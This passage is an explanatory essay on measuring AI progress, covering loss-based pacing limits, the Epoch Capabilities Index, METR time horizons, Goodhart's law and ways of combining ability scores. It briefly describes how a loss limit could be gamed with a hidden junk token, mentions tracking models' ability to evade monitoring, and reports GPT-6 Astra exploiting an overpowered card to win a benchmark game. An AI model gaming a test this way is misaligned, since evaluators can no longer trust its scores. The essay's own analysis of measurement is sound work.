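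Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has about twice as many possible tokens, so it tends to use fewer, longer ones that are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't adjust its figures for this, they understate the progress made before 2026, and the acceleration was smaller than it looks.

Even a real acceleration may be temporary. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research all at once. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the curve, since he sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, as Techkoll reports, but the change is less obvious, partly because its loss had kept falling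 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If gw is right, OpenAI's curve should flatten once the company has caught up, whereas it should stay steep or get steeper if AI systems are speeding up the research.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was less keen on using loss as a limit, for three reasons given in oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, a developer can shift the number by changing the training mix or the test format, and such a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

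The summary also gives the figures below. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. I added whether OpenAI trained each model to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
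| o3 | Yes | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.002 fall in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would have raised the score by less than one point, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in three Claude Sonnet models, which have nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

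Kaplan presumably chose these cases because they make his point. Loss can still be useful, since the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of them a reasoning model, went as Pachocki would expect. A lower loss helped, and so did reinforcement learning. Raschka describes pretraining and later training as stages that depend on each other, because pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. A measure of pretraining alone therefore can't rank models that differ in their later training.

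Pachocki had conceded much of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that he raised himself, including advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies.

For now, each company's losses can be compared only with its own. One reason is that loss is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but the companies would also have to use the same test text, and someone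 would have to keep it out of all their training data.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Test scores are the obvious alternative to loss, but a benchmark becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93. The small gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 therefore doesn't mean that progress had nearly stopped.

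Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, found a way to join old benchmarks to new ones. They gave each model one number for capability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for slope, which is how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

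Here is how the joining works with a slope of 1 and invented scores.

1. Model A scores 50 percent on an old benchmark, so its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Call both 0.
2. Model B scores 88 percent on the old benchmark, which puts it at 2.
3. B scores only 27 percent on a new benchmark. The new benchmark must be 1 harder than B is capable, so its difficulty is 3.
4. Model C scores 73 percent on the new benchmark, which puts it at 4.

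Item response theory puts C 4 points ahead of A, although the two have never taken the same test. Examiners use this method to compare pupils who sat different papers. Ho and colleagues applied it to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and Epoch AI now publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that leading models score around 150. According to the notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version relies mostly on the company's private benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

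Ho and colleagues admit that a single number for capability is "over-simplified". It works as well as it does because one factor dominates most collections of benchmark scores. It works badly for a specialized model such as VibeThinker-3B, because any single number will understate its ability in mathematics or overstate its ability in science.

A single curve for the whole industry can also hide differences between companies. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and saw the 2024 acceleration at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, where progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps each company had a single burst of progress when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, someone who saw only the best score at each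 date could easily mistake the second burst for something new.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is given in hours. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have a model attempt the same tasks. The model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. Its time horizon is how long people take on tasks where the model's fitted success rate is 50 percent. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025 with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

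A model with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, or show that people can leave it alone with any job of that length. If the model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just over 70 minutes. An employer who needs it to succeed 99 percent of the time could give it only tasks of up to about 3 minutes.

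The level of the horizons is also less certain than their trend, which METR expresses as the time they take to double. METR measured a task's length by the average time people took to complete it, and used a rough estimate when nobody had. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in those times. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 10 hours might really be 4 or 23. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, which makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how long they take to double. The doubling time would be wrong, however, if METR gave the longest tasks to unusually good people, because the times for those tasks would be too short and the horizons of the best models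 too low.

### Do the intervals mean anything?

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values is meaningful. Places in a race are ordinal, since the top two runners may finish a second apart or an hour apart. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts. The claim that AI is speeding up requires more than an ordinal scale, because speed is a difference divided by time.

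A difference in loss is exactly the difference in the average number of bits needed to encode each token. But equal reductions in loss may not be equal gains in ability. Part of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a minimum, and nobody knows what it is. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes an eighth of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0, but half of it if the minimum is 0.6.

The intervals of the Epoch index depend on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. With a slope of 1, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.7. We could just as well use the odds themselves as the measure of capability. Four models at 0, 1, 2 and 3 would then be at 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20. Every predicted benchmark score would stay the same, but progress that had looked steady would look exponential.

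Hours seem a safer unit because a 20-hour task takes twice as long as a 10-hour one. But nobody knows whether a model must improve as much to go from 10-hour tasks to 20-hour ones as it did to go from one-hour tasks to two-hour ones. Longer tasks often need more specialised knowledge, so a model's longer time horizon may partly reflect greater knowledge.

A sharp break in a trend is more trustworthy than a gentle curve, because smoothly stretching a scale can bend a straight line but can't create or remove a corner. The disagreement about 2026 is therefore informative. If capability depended on loss alone, even in some complicated way, a sevenfold break in the loss trend would produce a sevenfold break in the capability trend at the same time. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows any break then.

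Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a 5 December note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models also differ in how well they use a long answer, such as by working through a problem in steps. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas the benchmarks in both indices let models write thousands. OpenAI's models could therefore have improved mainly through longer reasoning before 2026 and mainly through pretraining since. For the indices to keep rising steadily, though, gains from longer reasoning would have had to slow down just as gains from pretraining sped up, which would be a coincidence unless OpenAI had moved staff and computers from one to the other.

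### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone starts using it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Choosing which model to release by its score can inflate that score through luck alone. If a company trains 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, that score will be too high, on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations of the chance variation between versions. Companies can also train models for the kinds of task that people measure. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures, but not on an index based on a test called WeirdML. That test allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Epoch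 suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't concentrated on such conditions.

A limit on loss would reverse the incentive, since companies would want their models to look worse. Ivanov and Larsen and colleagues both describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A company could more subtly train a model to put 10 percent of its probability on a meaningless token at every step, and delete that token whenever the model is in use. This would raise the loss by 0.105, almost four times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, without making the model any less useful. An inspector with full access would probably notice this trick, but might miss others.

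Even honest companies would make the measure less informative. If they all trained up to the limit and stopped, their models would have about the same loss, so loss would explain as little about any differences in ability as knowledge did among the imaginary physicists.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit, using downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Their scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit would at most halve the rate of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would have good reason to put the spare money and computers into reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that they could use the time to look for better ways to train, which would let them advance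 quickly once the limit rose.

### When one number is enough

One number is enough when everything it leaves out stays about the same. If a team comparing two pretraining methods holds the tokenizer, the test text and the later training fixed, the method with the lower loss is almost certainly the better one. This is what Kaplan means by a research tool, and the team has no reason to fool itself.

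The Epoch index is good enough to show whether AI as a whole is improving faster than last year. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. Time horizons are good for tracking the automation of software work, and their doubling time is more useful than their level. None of these numbers helps much in choosing a model for a law firm, which needs to know how well the model handles contracts. They also don't help much in estimating how many times more intelligent this year's models are than last year's.

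A single number is hardest to use as a safety limit, because it would have to reflect every way a model could gain a dangerous ability, and companies would have strong reasons to find a way that didn't affect it. Neither side proposes relying on loss alone. Pachocki wants other measurements alongside it, and Kaplan, according to oaoage, wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, and would include it in a larger set of rules. A company could reasonably stop and test its model when the loss falls to 0.7, but no one should conclude that a model is safe because its loss is still 0.71.

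## How should abilities be combined when one can limit the rest?

The best way to combine abilities depends on how much strength in one can make up for weakness in another, which varies by task. A plain average always lets high scores offset low ones, so it may hide a missing ability. Formulas that penalize low scores more reveal the missing ability, but their results depend heavily on what number replaces a score of zero. Listing the abilities separately avoids both problems, though anyone choosing between two systems must still decide which abilities matter.

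### Ten abilities with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It adapts ten broad abilities from CHC theory, the hierarchy that psychologists built from human test scores, and gives each a tenth of the total. The table shows the scores as percentages of full marks.

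| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 20 | 40 |
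| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone rotates it | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 30 | 30 |
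| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they couldn't learn anything lasting after training. They began each session with no memory of the last one.

Full marks require mastering everything in the tests, including skills that many well-educated people lack, such as telling which of two notes is higher. GPT-5's total of 57 therefore doesn't mean that it had 57 percent of an ordinary adult's abilities.

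The weights are also less equal than they look. A system that can't see loses all ten points for visual processing and another four for visual working memory, which is more than it would lose for knowing no mathematics. Poor vision can lower the reasoning score too. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes an engineer's test in which models did much worse on ARC puzzles when the puzzles were made larger, even though their logic hadn't changed. Some of the points that GPT-5 lost for reasoning may therefore reflect poor vision.

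### Hiding a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the ten abilities depend on each other. Following a film, for example, takes hearing, vision and working memory. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power however good the others are.

They also describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to make up for the lack of another. A model without long-term memory can reread a long record of its work each time it answers, but this takes a lot of computation and becomes impractical for jobs that last weeks. A model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them instead, but searching a database doesn't give it a memory of its own experiences.

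The engine comparison fits badly with an average. A system with perfect scores for everything except long-term memory would average 90 percent, and so would one that is perfect except for its hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the system without long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

An average near the top of the scale leaves much less room for a weak ability. A system can't score 95 percent overall if any of its ten abilities is below 50, so a total of 95 is a more sensible milestone than it may seem. Adam Khoja, one of the definition's 33 authors, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring that high by the end of 2028. He and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering would probably close every gap except long-term memory, which needed a breakthrough.

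### Fourati's stricter averages

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the assumption of compensability, meaning that strength in one ability may make up for weakness in another. He replaces the plain average with a family of averages called generalised means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the *n* abilities, and *p* sets how much the formula lets high scores compensate for low ones. Suppose a system scores 90 for reasoning and 10 for memory.

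- With *p* at 1, the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean, 50.
- As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the square root of 90 × 10, or 30.
- With *p* at −1, it gives the harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/90 + 1/10), or 18.
- As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, 10.

A system that scored 50 for both abilities would get 50 for every value of *p*, so lower values reduce the result only when the two scores differ. Fourati's combined measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

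| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(Fourati's 58 comes from an earlier version of the GPT-5 scores.)

As outside evidence, Fourati notes that GPT-5's combined score of 24 is closer than 58 to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which were about 10 and 18 percent for two versions of the model. This is weak evidence, because a model's percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard the questions are. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 a few months later, but that is little evidence that its memory had become as strong as its mathematics.

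The positive manifold doesn't imply that human abilities reinforce each other, although Fourati also argues that it does. Thomson's bonds model produces the same correlations without any ability helping another. Even abilities that do help each other grow may not limit each other once they have developed.

### The number that replaces zero

If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero however good the other scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny number, or floor. He sets it at one millionth, and his results match a floor of one millionth of full marks, or 0.0001 percent. (His formula puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where one millionth would be a hundred times smaller and GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 10.)

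The choice of floor affects the combined score more than most of the individual scores do. This table uses GPT-5's published scores (90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30) and changes only the zero for long-term memory storage.

| Memory score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 57 | 15 | 0 | 23 |
| 1% | 57 | 39 | 9 | 36 |
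| 30% | 60 | 54 | 49 | 54 |

Raising the success rate on one ability from 0.0001 to 1 percent increases the geometric mean by more than 20 points, though no user would notice the difference. A further rise to 30 percent could make the system much more useful but adds only about 15 points. A test could also easily miss the first change, since a model with a true success rate of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

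Fourati used the last row as a guess at a future "GPT-6" and concluded that even modest improvements in the weakest abilities can greatly increase a system's overall coherence. But most of the increase in the geometric mean comes from raising scores above the floor.

A strict formula's result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided, since smaller divisions are more likely to include a zero. GPT-5 scored 70 for reasoning but zero on one small part of it, working out an unstated rule for sorting cards. When Fourati applied the geometric mean to the parts of reasoning, the score fell from 70 to 19 with the original weights and to 5 with equal weights.

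A geometric mean of people's abilities would give a profoundly deaf mathematician a very low score. It would also give a very low score to the amnesic patients who couldn't imagine a beach, even though their verbal intelligence was normal and their amnesia limited only some of their abilities.

The right formula depends on the work. Suppose for simplicity that GPT-5's scores are its chances of success. If an office has ten equally common kinds of task and each needs a different ability, GPT-5 will complete 57 percent of them, so the arithmetic mean is exactly right even though the memory score is zero. If every task needs all ten abilities, GPT-5 will complete none. Even with perfect memory, it would complete only 0.7 percent, the product of the other nine scores. Most real tasks need several abilities but not all ten, so neither case describes them well.

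Fourati accepts that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence. His curves show how much a total depends on compensation, but not how much compensation is possible in practice.

### Measuring a bottleneck directly

Researchers can test how much one ability limits another by changing only a system's memory. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a famous problem in mathematics, did badly at the small games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the difficulty to the testing software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

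ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a similar effect with a stronger model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's scores under two conditions. In the first, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the second, it also kept its reasoning and could compress long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
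| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With only its notes, Astra did better the more it reasoned, so extra reasoning partly made up for poor memory. With better memory, even low effort was enough for a nearly perfect score. Memory therefore was a bottleneck, but not an absolute one. An average would treat reasoning and memory as separate contributions and miss this relationship, while a strict bottleneck formula would leave no room for the extra reasoning to help. (The pattern has an exception: with reasoning switched off and only its notes, Astra scored 35.2 percent, better than at low effort.)

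These games require a model to remember what happened earlier in the same game. Remembering something from last week is harder, and GPT-5 scored zero on that ability.

### Do newer systems have long-term memory?

The 2025 scores are out of date, but as of August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project's website. Newer tests of learning from experience have produced mixed results.

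In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), leading models did not improve over 30 plays of Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and scored far below expert humans. That changed with GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI now reports that leading models score above the human median on average and occasionally match the top humans. Astra got perfect scores on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has banned.

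A high score on this test may not mean that a model learned much. The current version gives a model eight practice games, then scores it on the better of two more. A model that played well from the start would score well without learning anything, so the improvement over its first game would be a better measure of learning.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests systems on 120 office tasks, each with five levels that represent related assignments in the same job. A system must pass one level to reach the next, and later levels build on earlier work. The models don't change during the test, but they can keep notes and reusable procedures. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the levels and finished all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

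The benchmark's team takes these results as a sign that sustained learning is difficult for current systems. But the totals are close to what we'd expect if experience neither helped nor hurt. A system with a constant 75 percent chance of passing each level it reached would finish about 23 percent of the tasks and pass about 45 percent of the levels. If the later levels are harder, though, learning could have cancelled out the extra difficulty. Researchers could separate these effects by giving some systems the later levels without experience of the earlier ones.

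Other systems do gain lasting abilities from notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave unchanging models an external memory of which attempts had succeeded and what corrections people had made. One model succeeded 2.6 times as often with this memory as when it could only look things up in a fixed collection. The memory also helped the system solve 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed.

Keeping everything in memory can make a system worse. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a study in which some facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only added to its memory then scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can learn without changing the model itself, but warns that a badly managed memory fills up with irrelevant and misleading material.

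The right score depends on whether the notes count as part of the system. A score of zero would now be wrong for a system that keeps useful notes, though it may still be right for the same model without them.

### When a tool replaces an ability

OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra a way to keep notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a contortion. But a user who asks what failed yesterday may care only that Astra finds the answer.

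People use tools to replace abilities too. Someone who can't do long division can use a calculator, but only if they know which numbers to divide. A bottleneck formula should therefore count an ability as missing only if nothing available can replace it in that task. With good notes, GPT-5's geometric mean might rise from 15 to 54 without any change to the model. The higher score would be a reasonable measure of the model and notes together, but a misleading one of the model alone.

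In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and testing the model alone wouldn't show how well the product performs. (Ryan Burnell, who worked on this at Google DeepMind, also led the 2023 factor analysis of language models.) Burnell and colleagues admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Tools can also change what a test measures, since a system that looks up historical events on the internet isn't showing that it remembers them. They recommend giving people the same tools as the AI systems they are compared with.

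### DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues don't combine abilities into a single score. Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the others to work together.

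One proposal is to give private tests of each faculty to both systems and a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system's profile would then show the percentage of those adults it beats on each faculty. This would add the human sample that the 2025 definition lacks.

The framework is still mainly a plan, and its published profiles describe imaginary systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition to design tests for the five faculties that have the fewest good tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

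A profile can also set a higher standard than it seems to. One of the imaginary systems is above the human median on all ten faculties. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, only one person in eleven would match that, even though it sounds like a description of an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, one in 1,024 would.

Scoring a system by the percentage of people it outperforms can also exaggerate small differences. If nearly every adult recognises at least 99 percent of common objects in photographs, a system that recognises 97 percent would rank below almost everyone, though the difference might rarely matter.

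A profile doesn't fully avoid the problem of compensation either, because each faculty needs its own score, and someone has to decide whether an excellent memory for facts can make up for a poor memory for events. Reporting these parts separately would help, but a profile with a hundred scores would be hard to use.

### Creativity and the limits of human categories

Creativity isn't one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues note that people usually expect creative work to be new and good, but judgments of quality are subjective and differ between fields. Intelligent behaviour in general may also be new and good. They would instead test abilities that contribute to creativity, including knowledge of the world, problem solving and cognitive flexibility, which covers switching between ways of thinking and producing varied ideas.

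This fits the evidence that imagination draws on knowledge, but good scores on the parts don't guarantee that a system will combine them well. Bombelli's contemporaries, for example, also knew the cubic formula but didn't make his advance. The common factor in AI models' creativity scores also seems to reflect more than fluid reasoning, so it may be worth testing creativity separately.

The two frameworks even classify the same activity differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the task of listing uses for a pencil as retrieval from long-term memory, as CHC theory does. In DeepMind's framework, producing varied ideas is an executive function. Both descriptions are reasonable, because someone listing uses has to search their memory and avoid repeating themselves.

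Human categories may fit machines poorly in other ways. CHC theory's groups of abilities come from human scores, and Ilić and Gignac couldn't reproduce them in language models. Psychologists have good reason to separate working memory from long-term memory, because people can hold only a few items in mind at once. The distinction is less clear for a model that can reread a whole book before each answer. Burnell and colleagues would therefore measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. They also count forgetting outdated information as part of memory, so the agent that kept everything would score lower.

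Categories of human ability are still useful for testing whether a system can do what people do. They are less useful for predicting how it will fail, since it may have strengths that no person has and may compensate for weaknesses in ways that no person can.

### Choosing for a particular job

An average is convenient for tracking broad progress, and a bottleneck score can show that one weakness may matter more than the average indicates. For a particular job, it is better to start with a profile of abilities and set a minimum for each one that the job requires and no tool can replace. A hospital that wants a system to follow patients for months should insist on reliable memory, even if the system excels at mathematics, and can ignore its musical ability. A translator who works on one short letter at a time could choose a system with no long-term memory.
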